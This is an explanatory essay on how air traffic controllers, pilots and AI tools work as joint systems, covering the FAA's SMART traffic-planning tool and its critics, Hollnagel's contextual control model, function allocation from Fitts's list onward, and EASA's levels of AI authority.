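# Controllers, Pilots and AI Tools as Joint Systems: Trust, Task Allocation and Responsibility

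## Controllers, pilots and the AI tools they are given

Air traffic controllers work from airport towers and radar centres to keep aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic moving in good order. Pilots fly the routes and heights that controllers approve. Both professions have worked with computers for decades. Autopilots hold an airliner's height and course through most of a flight, and radar software has warned controllers about aircraft on converging paths since the 1970s. Newer tools use artificial intelligence (AI) to spot problems, forecast traffic, suggest solutions and, in some designs, carry them out.

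Whether such a tool makes flying safer or smoother depends on how people use it as well as on the software. A good forecast is of little use to a controller who has no time to read it, and a mediocre one can do harm if nobody questions it. Many researchers therefore study the person, the tool and the procedures that link them as a joint system, and judge it by how well the whole system stays in control. The end user is the controller or pilot who works with the tool in operations.

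### Who decides what, and how fast

An en-route controller looks after aircraft that are cruising, or climbing and descending between cruise and the area around an airport. Each controller has a sector, a block of airspace with fixed limits in area and height, and talks by radio to every aircraft in it. The controller's main duty is separation, which means keeping any two aircraft at least the required distance apart. In most en-route airspace under radar, that distance is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close a five-mile gap in about 19 seconds, so the controller has to notice the problem well before they are that close. A conflict is a predicted loss of the required distance. The controller resolves it by changing an aircraft's clearance, the permission to fly a particular route, height or speed. The pilot reads the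 new clearance back, and the controller listens for mistakes.

At many centres a planning controller sits beside the en-route controller and looks further ahead, agreeing with neighbouring sectors where and at what height each flight will cross the boundary, so that fewer conflicts reach the colleague on the radio. Tower controllers manage the runways and taxiways, largely by looking out of the window, and decide who may land, take off or cross a runway. Traffic managers, who do not talk to aircraft, compare the number of flights heading for a sector or airport with the number it can handle, and delay or reroute some when there are too many.

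On an airliner, one pilot flies, by hand or through the autopilot, while the other monitors the flight and usually works the radio. They commonly swap roles between flights, but the captain has final authority over the aircraft in either role. The crew can refuse a clearance it judges unsafe and may deviate from one in an emergency.

The time available for a decision varies widely between these jobs. A crew deciding whether to abandon a take-off has a second or two. An en-route controller usually has some minutes to settle a conflict, a planning controller has perhaps 20, and traffic managers work hours ahead. The less time people have, the less chance they have to check what a computer proposes. A traffic manager can call a colleague to ask whether a reroute makes sense, but a pilot with another aircraft half a minute away has no time to do that.

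### What the tools give their users

It helps to sort tools by how much of a task they do before a person takes over. Most of the examples below are older automation, but AI tools can work at any of the same levels.

| What the user gets | In the control room | In the cockpit | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | Map of aircraft on the airport surface | Weather radar picture | Notice the problem, and everything after that |
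| A prediction | Number of flights due in a sector | Fuel expected at landing | Judge whether it matters |
| An alert | Warning that two aircraft may pass too close | Warning of terrain ahead | Find a response |
| A recommendation | Proposed order of landing | Collision-avoidance command to climb or descend | Accept, change or refuse it, as far as procedures allow |
| An action carried out | Automatic offer of a flight to the next sector | Autopilot levelling off at the selected height | Supervise, and step in |

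The information row is the least contentious. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, has been fitting towers with a display called SAI that shows what is on the airport's surface. The FAA counted 100 towers where it was working, with another 44 airports planned by the end of 2026. The display makes no recommendations, and controllers who distrust it can check by looking out of the window.

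Who decides depends on more than the type of output a tool produces. An airliner's collision-avoidance system produces a recommendation, in that a pilot has to act on it. Yet procedures require crews to follow it even when a controller has just told them to do the opposite, and to begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds. A computer's proposed landing order is also a recommendation, but a controller can rearrange it at will. On some Airbus types, the autopilot can fly the avoidance manoeuvre itself, which turns the same advice into an action without changing the calculation behind it. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has a scale of AI levels based largely on this division between advising and acting.

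A single product can also cover several rows. JARVIS, a European research project, has been developing three digital assistants, described in *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation* on CORDIS, the EU's research portal. The cockpit assistant increases automation to help pilots handle complicated situations and reduce their workload. The control-centre assistant forecasts short-term traffic, corrects errors in flight plans and gives controllers tactical recommendations. The airport assistant detects intrusions and helps with aircraft turnaround and passenger flow through the terminal. Stefano Riverso of Collins Aerospace, who coordinates the project, says the assistants "don't replace humans, but collaborate with them". This is a statement of intent, which the project planned to test on prototypes during 2025 with pilots and controllers in simulated and real environments.

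### Learned models and older automation

The collision-avoidance system is an example of rule-based automation. Engineers wrote down in advance what it should do, and anyone with the manual can follow the reasoning. Roughly, it estimates the time until two aircraft meet by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. If they are eight nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots, or 16 miles a minute, they have 30 seconds. That is below the 35-second threshold used at typical cruising heights, so if the aircraft are also too close in height, the system tells the crew to climb or descend.

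Developers of a learned model start with a large set of equations with adjustable numbers, rather than writing such a rule. They feed in past cases, for example radar tracks with the weather and the delays that followed, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the outputs match what happened. This method can pick up patterns that nobody would have thought to write down, such as how traffic across a whole region diverts around a line of storms.

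However, such a model can fail without warning outside the conditions it learned from. Suppose a military exercise closes a block of airspace that was open throughout the years of training data. The model still produces a forecast in the same format and with the same apparent precision, and the display may not show the traffic manager that this forecast is close to a guess. Developers can add a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs, though it may miss some. The reasons behind a forecast are also hard to see, because the model combines thousands or millions of numbers to produce it, and there may be no step between the weather data and the forecast that a person can read.

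Older automation has also failed in hidden ways. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, in each case acting on readings from one faulty sensor. MCAS was entirely rule-based, which did little to help the crews in the minutes they had. But investigators could trace exactly which rule had acted on which reading, and engineers could change that rule. With a learned model, it is harder to trace the cause of a failure and to give users a list of situations in which to be wary.

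The field pays close attention to the user's attitude to the tool and uses some everyday words in a narrow sense. Trust is the user's attitude that the tool will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the act of following the tool's advice or leaving a task to it. An overloaded controller may rely on a tool without trusting it much. Calibration is how closely a user's trust matches the trust the tool deserves. Authority is the ability to decide without approval from the other member of the joint system. Responsibility is the duty to do a task or secure an outcome.

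### SMART, the FAA's traffic-planning tool

In September 2026 the FAA began using an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) on traffic around Washington. Three vendors were working on the project that spring, and one participant said the project was not focused on "safety critical functions" (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*). In June the agency chose Air Space Intelligence, a fairly small company that already supplied software to the dispatchers who plan flights at Alaska Airlines and other carriers. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years.

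Officials said in the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the announcement of the award, that staff had to collect weather, airport capacity and other data from numerous screens and spreadsheets, and that the agency reacted to bottlenecks it could have foreseen. The company is therefore building a new data system for the FAA's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, and, within it, SMART, which looks for congestion that the agency could prevent before aircraft depart, in some cases weeks or months ahead.

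SMART draws on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. It uses these to predict where demand will exceed capacity and proposes changes to departure times and routes, with updates through the day. *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, an FAA fact sheet, calls it a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems and says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The "conflicts" that the fact sheet says SMART identifies are largely clashes of schedule and route, hours before any controller would see a conflict on radar. The fact sheet says that SMART uses AI but doesn't describe the kind of model or how it behaves in conditions unlike its training data.

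Early coverage was unclear about who uses SMART. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, repeated a New York Times description of recommendations that controllers could "heed or ignore". Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, describes a longer chain. FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, which forwards them to the facilities that run the affected airspace. Local managers there decide whether to act. The direct users are therefore planners and managers, who have authority over the plan, while controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft separated. A controller on the radio sees the result as traffic arriving at a different time or by a different route, and a crew sees it as a changed departure time or flight plan.

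That split explains much of the criticism. On launch day, 21 September, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, called for SMART's immediate suspension and said the FAA should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs". *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool* (Belmore, 2026) reports Beyer's account that the FAA had neither consulted controllers on the design nor trained them before local airports adopted the tool. He wanted it suspended until controllers had given their views and independently verified stress tests had shown it to be safe. Independent verification matters more here than it might elsewhere because the FAA buys and operates SMART and is also the national safety regulator.

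AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* quotes Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, as saying before the launch that "Humans will separate airplanes". At the launch the union was careful to say only that it had had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART, and so could not speak to its effect on the workforce. In NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the retired controller Dave Riley played down fears of a rogue AI, since people would still keep aircraft apart, but doubted that the tool would do much about the shortage of controllers. Other weaknesses showed on the day of the launch, when a blown circuit in Philadelphia and a severed backup cable in New Jersey forced the FAA to pause flights across the Northeast.

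More than two dozen members of Congress then asked for a pause. In a letter dated 9 October, Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) and the other signatories wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff. Several sources had told them that frontline workers heard of the launch "mere days in advance or not at all". They also objected to testing the tool in Washington less than two years after a mid-air collision near Reagan National killed 67 people, and pointed to recent unpredictable behaviour by AI systems elsewhere. Shepardson (2026) reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that they asked for an answer by 19 October.

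Officials have mostly answered by describing the limits of SMART's role: it cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft, FAA staff review every recommendation, and local managers can decline. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, told Reuters that it was "transformational" and that better tools would lead to better decisions, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*. When the contract was awarded, Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, described the technology as commercially proven. On 1 October he discussed how it works in an interview with Rose (2026), *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. Beyer said that a conversation with Bedford had eased part of the worry, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

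These assurances deal well with the fear that software will direct aircraft, but they do less to answer the questions about testing and training. If a forecast is too low, a sector can receive more flights than its controllers can comfortably handle, even if every formal safeguard is in place and a manager has approved the plan. The right to refuse a recommendation also does little good if the person holding it cannot tell a sound one from a poor one. Experience with airline dispatchers is relevant evidence, but the FAA has to balance all operators' flights, while an airline plans only its own.

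On 10 November, 50 days after SMART's launch, the FAA announced that it was extending the system to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres in the country. Ryan (2026) noted in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training, including those about a planned 90-day evaluation period and the standards SMART would have to meet before it went national. In those 50 days, the agency said, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day across three large airports, and about 30 hours of flying time in all. The savings are encouraging, but they are averages for the rerouted flights alone. They do not show how often the forecasts were wrong, how many recommendations local managers turned down, or how the new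 routes affected the workload of the controllers who received the traffic.

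## The user and the tool modelled as one system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people work with complicated technology, have argued since 1983 that the right thing to study is the combination of people and their tools, which they call a joint cognitive system. The savings that the FAA reported for SMART don't show whether its staff and the tool did better together than the staff had done before.

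Hollnagel and Woods define a cognitive system as one that can change its behaviour based on experience to keep a process in order when disturbances push it towards disorder. A controller with a radar screen, a radio and a set of procedures fits this definition, though the screen alone does not. Hollnagel and Woods judge a joint system by whether it stays in control, which means keeping a process, such as the traffic in a sector, within acceptable bounds. They ask how the system notices a problem, picks an action and recovers from a surprise, whichever member does the work, and pay less attention to what goes on inside the person's head. Much other research treats the person as a processor of information with limited memory and attention, and the tool as a source of inputs.

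### The contextual control model

Hollnagel published the theory's central model, the contextual control model (COCOM), in 1993. It describes work as a cycle in which an event, such as a pilot's request, changes the controller's understanding of the traffic. That understanding guides an action, and the action, together with the wind and other people's decisions, produces the next event. The cycle also includes anticipation, since a controller who expects two aircraft to converge looks for signs of it and may act before it happens.

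The quality of control varies with the situation, and Hollnagel distinguished four modes of control. The table is based on the summary in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026).

| Mode | Goals in mind | Time the user feels there is | Checking of results | Basis for the next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Plenty | Elaborate | Models and predictions |
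| Tactical | Several, but limited | Enough | Detailed | Plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Barely enough | Concrete | Habit and association |
| Scrambled | One | Too little | Rudimentary | Chance |

People move between the modes mainly as the time they believe they have grows or shrinks. A wrong action under pressure uses up time and leaves the goal further away, which makes the next choice even more hurried. A correct action brings the goal closer and makes the remaining time feel longer. Predictability matters for a similar reason, because a controller who can foresee what the traffic and the tool will do can use the time to prepare instead of reacting to surprises.

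In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues ran what they describe as the first independent test of the model. They gave 24 teams of four people, mostly students, about an hour to balance supply and demand on a simulated gas network, and a researcher assigned each minute of video to one of the model's control modes. Hollnagel had predicted that people would move through the modes one step at a time, and 275 of the 280 changes were between neighbouring modes. No team went straight from strategic to scrambled. Teams who sat together spent more time in the tactical mode than teams working from separate rooms, which fits the idea that control depends on the working arrangement as well as on the people in it.

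The coding weakens this result somewhat. A second researcher checked only three of the 24 tapes, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.79, which is good but leaves room for disagreement. A rater who knows the modes form a scale may also tend to code a team as moving one step at a time, which would produce part of the pattern.

Woltjer and colleagues observed airline crews in a research simulator. In a Boeing 747 scenario, wind disrupted the landing approach, the autopilot stopped following the selected heading, and birds then knocked out one engine and damaged two more. Three industry experts scored each crew on the share of desirable actions it took. The researchers then coded nine crews from the upper and lower ends of the scores. One crew made time to assess the engines, worked between the tactical and strategic modes, and took 71% of the actions the experts wanted for that problem.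 Another turned towards the runway early, left itself too little time, fell into the scrambled mode and scored 14%.

Mode and score did not always correspond closely. Two crews both scored 57% on the engines, although the researchers judged one mostly strategic and the other opportunistic. Choosing crews from the ends of the range also makes any link look stronger. The two measures overlap as well, since the experts gave credit for reviewing the aircraft's condition and the coders counted careful evaluation as a sign of better control. The researchers ran no statistical test because neither measure has equal steps.

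Their second experiment used an Airbus A330 with an overheating engine, a lightning strike and a storm approaching Amsterdam. They applied Hollnagel's extended model, which layers several control cycles, from moving the levers to choosing a destination. Four of the nine crews landed at Amsterdam, against the experts' preference. Some had become absorbed in the engines and the immediate flight path and discussed other airports only when they had nearly reached Amsterdam, while others had chosen quickly on little information. In the five minutes after deciding to abandon the flight, planning made up 76% of the activity of crews that ended up in Brussels and 52% for those that landed at Amsterdam. A joint system can therefore control the immediate flight path well but plan poorly for the next half-hour.

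### A tool that fails in heavy traffic

Suppose an en-route controller is in radio contact with 16 aircraft during a storm. A conflict-detection tool lists the pairs that may come too close, most urgent first, and the controller exercises tactical control by resolving them in that order several minutes ahead. Then the tool stops receiving changes to the aircraft's routes, but the list on the screen looks the same as before.

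A climbing airliner asks to go around a storm, and the controller agrees. The new route points it almost head-on at another flight, and it will soon climb through that flight's altitude. The tool would normally have listed the pair eight minutes ahead, but it has frozen and shows nothing, so the controller assumes that the pair is safe and turns to another problem. By the time the controller notices the two aircraft on the radar, they are 40 nautical miles apart and closing at 16 miles a minute, which leaves a little over two minutes until they are within five miles of each other.

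A single instruction to stop the climb solves the conflict, but the controller now knows that the list is wrong and doesn't know how long it has been wrong. Sixteen aircraft make 120 possible pairs. A glance at heights and directions rules out most of them, but the controller has to fit the check between calls from other pilots who want to avoid the storm. Control becomes opportunistic as the controller begins to deal with whichever pair looks worst. A misheard reply or another late discovery could use up the remaining time, and the next instruction may then be little better than a guess.

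To gain time, the controller can stop several climbs at once, so that those aircraft stay at separate heights for a few minutes. The planning controller can check half the sector, and the supervisor can ask neighbouring sectors to hold traffic back. These steps let the controller plan again, even though the tool is still faulty.

The controller detected the conflict late and the tool had lost a data feed, but examining either one alone would miss a third fault. An empty space on the list could mean "no conflict" or "no data", and the controller had no way to tell which. *A framework for describing interaction* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) offers a way to locate such faults by marking on a timeline when a person can perceive something, decide and act. Here the controller's decisions made sense given what they had perceived, so better training in resolving conflicts would not have helped.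 Lundberg and Johansson also note that conflict-detection tools add a display without removing the old ones, so controllers must choose between sources just when they are short of time.

### Where the system ends

The example put the boundary around one sector, but under the theory the analyst chooses where to put it. Harris compares Hollnagel's possible boundaries in air transport to the skins of an onion, where the layer to stop at depends on the question under study.

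Many studies draw the boundary of the system at the cockpit. Hutchins, in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, treats the whole flight deck as one cognitive system and traces how its instruments and procedures pass information around. This shows how two pilots and an autopilot share a task, but it treats a controller's instruction as an outside event and leaves out the reasons for it. Such a study may even leave out the cabin. AeroSafety World's *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2010) describes accidents in which pilots had discouraged cabin crew from reporting technical problems, or cabin crew had hesitated to report threats they had seen.

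In a wider version, pilots and air traffic control form a single traffic-flow system, with airlines and airports as its surroundings. *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), guidance from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), includes Hollnagel's diagram of this system. The wider boundary shows how solving a problem for one member can create one for another. A detour around a storm makes a flight safer, but several such detours give the controller more crossing points to watch. The wider view also loses detail, and at the scale of a region's traffic, a list that freezes on one controller's screen is easy to overlook.

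New technology can also move the boundary. Hollnagel (2007), in *Flight decks and free flight*, made this argument about free flight, a plan to give crews more freedom over their own routes. Researchers had concentrated on the extra work for pilots, but Hollnagel expected the structure of the work to change both in the air and on the ground. An experiment by Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To intervene or not to intervene*, supports this. They taught controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers the rules of a future system in which controllers would step in only for exceptions, and had them resolve a series of incidents together. The experiment revealed a double bind for controllers that a study of the cockpit alone could not have found. Intervening early takes back the freedom that the system was meant to give, but intervening late leaves little time to solve a problem that the controller has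 not been following.

Some cases involve more than one joint system. *Mixed-fleet flying in commercial aviation* describes pilots who fly slightly different aircraft within the same roster. They carry habits from one joint system into another, so an analysis of either aircraft alone would not show where a wrong habit came from.

### The controllers' federation and its programme

IFATCA bases its position on AI on the view that the controller and the tool form one system. Its slogan is "technology that makes us smarter – not smarter technology". It says designers should extend what controllers can do, for example by showing them how a storm is likely to spread, rather than replace them with software. It also advises against the usual scales of automation levels, because it thinks they treat full automation as the goal.

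Proponents of the joint-system view mainly criticise "left-over" design, in which engineers automate everything they know how to automate and leave the rest to the user. Their argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983. Designers can't foresee every situation, so the software handles the cases they did foresee and the user gets the strange and urgent ones, often with little warning and with less practice after months of quiet supervision. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper on electric air taxis, reports that equipment faults were a threat in 55% of major incidents that pilots kept from becoming catastrophes. In over 45% of the incidents involving these faults, no checklist or procedure covered the fault. These figures show that people do fill gaps in design, but not that people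 are better overall, because the data exclude incidents that pilots failed to rescue and those that automation prevented.

IFATCA also counts designers as part of the joint system. It describes operations as two linked processes, preparation and real-time adaptation. Designers, trainers and managers do most of the preparing, over months or years, and controllers adapt within seconds or minutes. If a designer assumes that a data feed never stops, the controller discovers that assumption when the feed stops. IFATCA therefore concludes that designers and managers share responsibility for the result.

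The federation's position has since become more specific. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026), presented to its conference in Bucharest in April, describes AI tools as "assistants" that add information about weather, traffic and sector load, while controllers and supervisors keep charge of strategy and final decisions. The working group suspects that researchers expect too much of AI in separating aircraft, the core of the job, and sees more promise in forecasting and in processing speech and images. It would accept extra workload from a tool only if the tool brought a tangible gain in safety. It also says designers should plan for the tool's failure, with clear modes, fallback procedures, training and displays that help controllers take tasks back quickly.

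These demands are sensible, and the frozen list shows why the last one matters, but some of the theory behind them is overstated. IFATCA maintains that automation can exist only where someone fully controls the conditions it works in, yet autopilots hold altitude through turbulence that nobody controls. A more defensible claim is that automation needs a person nearby when conditions leave the range its designers planned for. The federation also represents people whose jobs are at stake, so its confidence that aviation can't do without them needs independent support.

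### Tool, teammate or hybrid

Treating the user and the AI as one system leaves open what role the AI plays in it. Aviation rules mostly treat it as a tool. Neogi and colleagues point out that US standards for large aeroplanes require equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and to let the crew intervene, which assumes that the aircraft is an instrument of the pilots responsible for it. If the AI is a tool, results should depend mainly on how accurate and usable it is, and users should be able to put it aside and carry on much as before. Evidence that users did worse after a failure than colleagues who had never had the tool would count against this view. The controller with the frozen list was at risk of doing worse in this way, having stopped searching for the conflicts that the list normally caught.

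In the teammate model, the person and the AI depend on each other's work towards a shared goal. EASA uses the term human-AI teaming for Level 2 of its scale, and NASA researchers have studied such teams for air taxis and drones. Neogi and colleagues say a teammate must be able to observe its surroundings, make decisions and learn from the results with more independence than current systems have. Calling a system an "agent" does little to show that it is a teammate, since *A socio technical analysis of functional properties* counts even the systems and artefacts in the cockpit of a DC-9, a 1960s airliner, as agents.

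The teammate model implies that communication and mutual checking matter as well as accuracy. Given two equally accurate AIs, the one that shares its plans and responds to the user's should produce better joint results. If it didn't, or if communicating took more time than it saved, the tool model would be enough. Neogi and colleagues report a simulation of mutual checking by a group at Penn State University. The group modelled a day of drone deliveries with 60 flights and one weakening battery, and varied who had which information and when they checked it. No arrangement detected the weakening battery perfectly. Checking added work and messages, and under a heavy load it came too late to help. The simulated agents were simpler than people, so the result reflects limits of time and information, and real crews may do better or worse. Still, whenever an AI has authority to act and a person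 is responsible for the outcome, that person has to monitor the AI, which adds work.

In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues (2024) at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore object that teaming divides the work into fixed human and AI roles. They propose a more closely integrated hybrid in which the roles shift from moment to moment. In their example of conflict resolution, the AI learns that a particular controller prefers altitude changes to course changes and adapts its suggestions to match. It also estimates stress from eye movements or the voice, takes on more tasks when the controller is overloaded, and hands some back when the controller's attention wanders.

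The hybrid should do better than a fixed division of work when traffic rises and falls quickly. It would count against this prediction if controllers lost track of who was doing what, or if the same AI performed just as well with fixed roles. Pham and colleagues present the hybrid as a concept and report no trial of it. COCOM gives a reason for caution, since the AI would rearrange the work just when the controller had the least time to notice. The loss of predictability could then outweigh the time gained. The proposal also has an internal conflict, because the controller has final authority, yet the "most capable entity" is supposed to be in control at any given moment. The paper doesn't explain whose judgement prevails when the AI rates itself as more capable and the controller disagrees.

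Continuous learning adds a practical difficulty. In work described by Neogi and colleagues, a team led by Collins Aerospace trained an AI co-pilot to learn when a pilot wanted warnings about a doubtful sensor. The AI's preferences settled after about 35 trials using scripted responses instead of a live pilot, but the final threshold was sensitive to the starting values. If a single warning threshold is that sensitive, an AI that keeps relearning a controller's whole way of working will be hard to predict and approve.

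Teams and hybrids also differ less sharply than Pham and colleagues suggest. Neogi and colleagues report that MIT researchers examined 101 interactions in aerospace systems and found that, in some, members shared authority or passed it between them. These arrangements were more common in systems not yet in service. A useful experiment would give controllers the same AI with fixed roles and with shifting roles, make the AI fail in both conditions, and measure how long the controllers take to regain control.

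### From the model to design requirements

A sceptical engineer could agree with all this and still find it of little use. If every part of the joint system affects every other part, and the analyst chooses where the system ends, the theory can explain any failure afterwards without helping anyone decide what to build.

IFATCA addresses this with a four-step method. Managers first explain why they want the technology, whether it solves the right problem and how they will deal with the surprises it causes. A team then rates the tool's effect, from −2 to +2, on each element of the ten controller competencies listed by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. A conflict-detection tool might score +2 for detecting conflicts and −1 for managing degraded equipment. Next, a human-factors specialist studies how controllers actually work, including how they judge a situation, coordinate with colleagues and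 recover from errors. Finally, before the tool goes live, controllers test it in scenarios drawn from real traffic, with the load rising to the limit of its capacity.

Applied to the frozen list, the method would give engineers a design requirement and a way to test it. The specialist would ask, among other things, whether controllers were ever unsure how reliable their data were. The answer would lead to a requirement that the list show the age of its data and go visibly blank when the feed stops. The test would include a silent failure in heavy traffic, and the team would time how long controllers took to notice it. Feigh's work on airline operations also suggests that the theory can guide design. In *Incorporating multiple patterns of activity into the design of cognitive work support systems*, Feigh (2011) used the four control modes to design a prototype that supported people differently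 as their situation changed, and had experts evaluate it.

So the strong form of the objection fails, but the method still leaves a lot to judgement. It has no pass mark and no rule for weighing a +2 against a −1. The scores will also depend on who gives them, because controllers understand the work and designers understand the tool. IFATCA warns of bias among controllers who oppose the technology, and says its findings await further validation. Two competent teams could follow all four steps and agree that the list must go blank when its data are too old, yet disagree on whether "too old" means five seconds or thirty.

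## How tasks and authority are divided

IFATCA's method assesses a tool after someone proposes it. By then, a designer has usually decided which parts of the job the software will do and which the controller or pilot will keep. Human-factors specialists call this choice function allocation, and its best-known rule of thumb comes from air traffic control.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control in the United States. It listed six things that people do better than machines: detect faint sights and sounds, perceive patterns, improvise, recall relevant facts after a long time, reason from particular cases to general rules, and exercise judgement. It also listed five things that machines do better: respond quickly and with precise force, repeat routine work, store information briefly and then erase it, calculate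 from general rules, and do many things at once.

Taken literally, the list means breaking the job into functions and giving each one to whichever side performs it better. In an en-route sector, the software would project the aircraft's paths, which is calculation, and the controller would choose how to resolve a conflict, which takes judgement. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), an EU-funded guide for designers with little training in human factors, treats the list as a good starting point that designers should go beyond.

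The 1951 list treats abilities as fixed, but they can change with workload. A controller who has attention to spare for checking a projection with four aircraft has none with 16 in a storm, so whether the human or the machine performs better can change within the hour. The engineer William Rouse pointed out in 1994 that either could often do the task acceptably. In those cases, a list of strengths doesn't settle which should do it. Learned models can also now recognise speech and images and generalise from examples, abilities that the list assigns to humans.

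The recipe also assumes that moving a function to a machine leaves the rest of the job unchanged. Researchers call this the substitution myth. A controller who projects the paths by eye builds up a picture of the traffic and uses it a minute later to choose a resolution. When software does the projection, the controller loses this way of building the picture, so choosing a resolution becomes harder, and the controller must also watch the software. Two columns of separate strengths also omit the work of coordinating them, such as passing on a change of route, which failed in the example of the frozen list.

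Kaliardos, who works at the FAA, argues in *Enough Fluff* (2022) that no general theory can predict which functions a machine will perform well, because so much depends on the details of the function, the algorithm and the conditions. On this view, planners should rely on demonstrations of each function in the setting where it will be used.

Fitts was more careful than many later users of the list. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group* (2024) notes that he wanted people's roles in the future system to be "active rather than passive" and valued human flexibility. A designer who applied the eleven statements mechanically and left the controller to watch a screen would be going against Fitts's advice.

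### Four stages instead of two columns

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a more detailed way to describe how a task is allocated. They divided the task into four stages, modelled on how people process information, and treated the amount of automation at each stage as a separate choice.

Acquiring information covers sensing and sorting data, as when an electronic flight strip highlights an aircraft with a problem. Analysing information includes prediction, as when a display for converging runways projects one aircraft's approach onto the path of another so that the controller does not have to do so mentally. Deciding means generating options and choosing among them. Acting means doing what a person would otherwise do by hand or voice, as when a route sent from the ground loads directly into an airliner's flight computer.

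Researchers often describe the amount of automation using a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At step 1 the computer gives no help. At step 4 it suggests one option, at step 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At step 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at step 10 it acts and ignores the person.

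A tool can automate each of four stages to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An airliner's ground-proximity warning system detects terrain, assesses the danger and recommends a manoeuvre, but leaves the pilot to carry it out. The automatic ground-collision systems on some fighter jets differ mainly at the last stage, where they take control if the pilot does not respond.

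Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also proposed a design procedure. The designer picks a function, chooses a stage and level of automation, and estimates the effect on the user's workload and awareness. The designer then checks reliability and cost, and starts again if the design fails. SafeTeam objects that the designer learns about the effects on the user only after spending time and money on the automation. It also warns against treating a level as a target, because a level can only describe what a design does.

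### Goals, tasks and patterns

EASA developed its scale of AI levels from the four-stage model. EASA (2024) describes the scale in the second issue of its concept paper, which is guidance for companies seeking approval for machine-learning tools and is not yet binding.

The scheme starts from a goal, which is the purpose the user and the AI work towards. A high-level task is a cluster of tasks that serves the goal, described at the highest level at which the user and the AI interact. A task is a discrete, complete activity within that cluster. At any moment, a task belongs to either the user or the AI, not both, though it can be reassigned later.

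For pilots, EASA gives the example of a descent. The goal is to manage the flight profile, and the high-level task is to descend the aircraft. The AI is responsible for speed and operates the throttles and airbrakes. The pilot is responsible for attitude (the angle at which the aircraft points) and trim (the adjustment that holds that angle without constant pressure on the controls). The pilot does not interfere with the throttles.

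The pilot's and the AI's tasks affect each other because both control the same aircraft. Suppose the engines are already at idle and the pilot steepens the descent by one degree. Gravity then adds about 20 knots a minute at first, and the AI can only use the airbrakes to hold the speed. If it extends them, the aircraft sinks faster and the pilot has to adjust the attitude. Each can do its own task correctly and still make the other's much harder, so each needs some warning before the other acts.

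EASA has two more terms for how such a division may change. The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that either the user or the AI could hold. The allocation pattern is who holds which of those tasks at a given moment. For example, an AI that manages altitude might have access only to the flaps, thrust, autopilot and horizontal control surfaces. This scheme stays the same throughout the flight, but the pattern changes as the AI goes from controlling several of these at once during the initial climb to only monitoring and adjusting speed in the cruise.

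Whether the designer fixes the patterns of task allocation in advance affects training and testing. If five tasks can each go to either of two team members, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible patterns. Crews are unlikely to practise all 32, but if the designer permits only three, they can practise all three in a simulator.

### Authority at each level

EASA uses four terms for how much authority the user keeps once the AI acts automatically. In directed operation, the user has full authority because they can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. In supervised operation, the user has partial authority because the AI makes some decisions fairly independently, though the user can still intervene in every action. In safeguarded operation, the user has limited authority and overrides selected decisions when an alert shows that safety requires it. In non-supervised operation, no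 user takes part.

EASA's levels of AI follow from these terms. At Level 1, the AI supports a person who decides. Level 1A improves the information or its analysis, and Level 1B helps the user choose between options. At Level 2, the AI selects actions or carries them out automatically. Level 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, is directed operation, in which the AI follows a pattern set in advance to help users reach their own goal. Level 2B, called collaboration, is supervised operation, in which the user and the AI pursue a shared goal, keep a common picture of the situation, and reassign tasks as they go. Operation is safeguarded at Level 3A and non-supervised at Level 3B.

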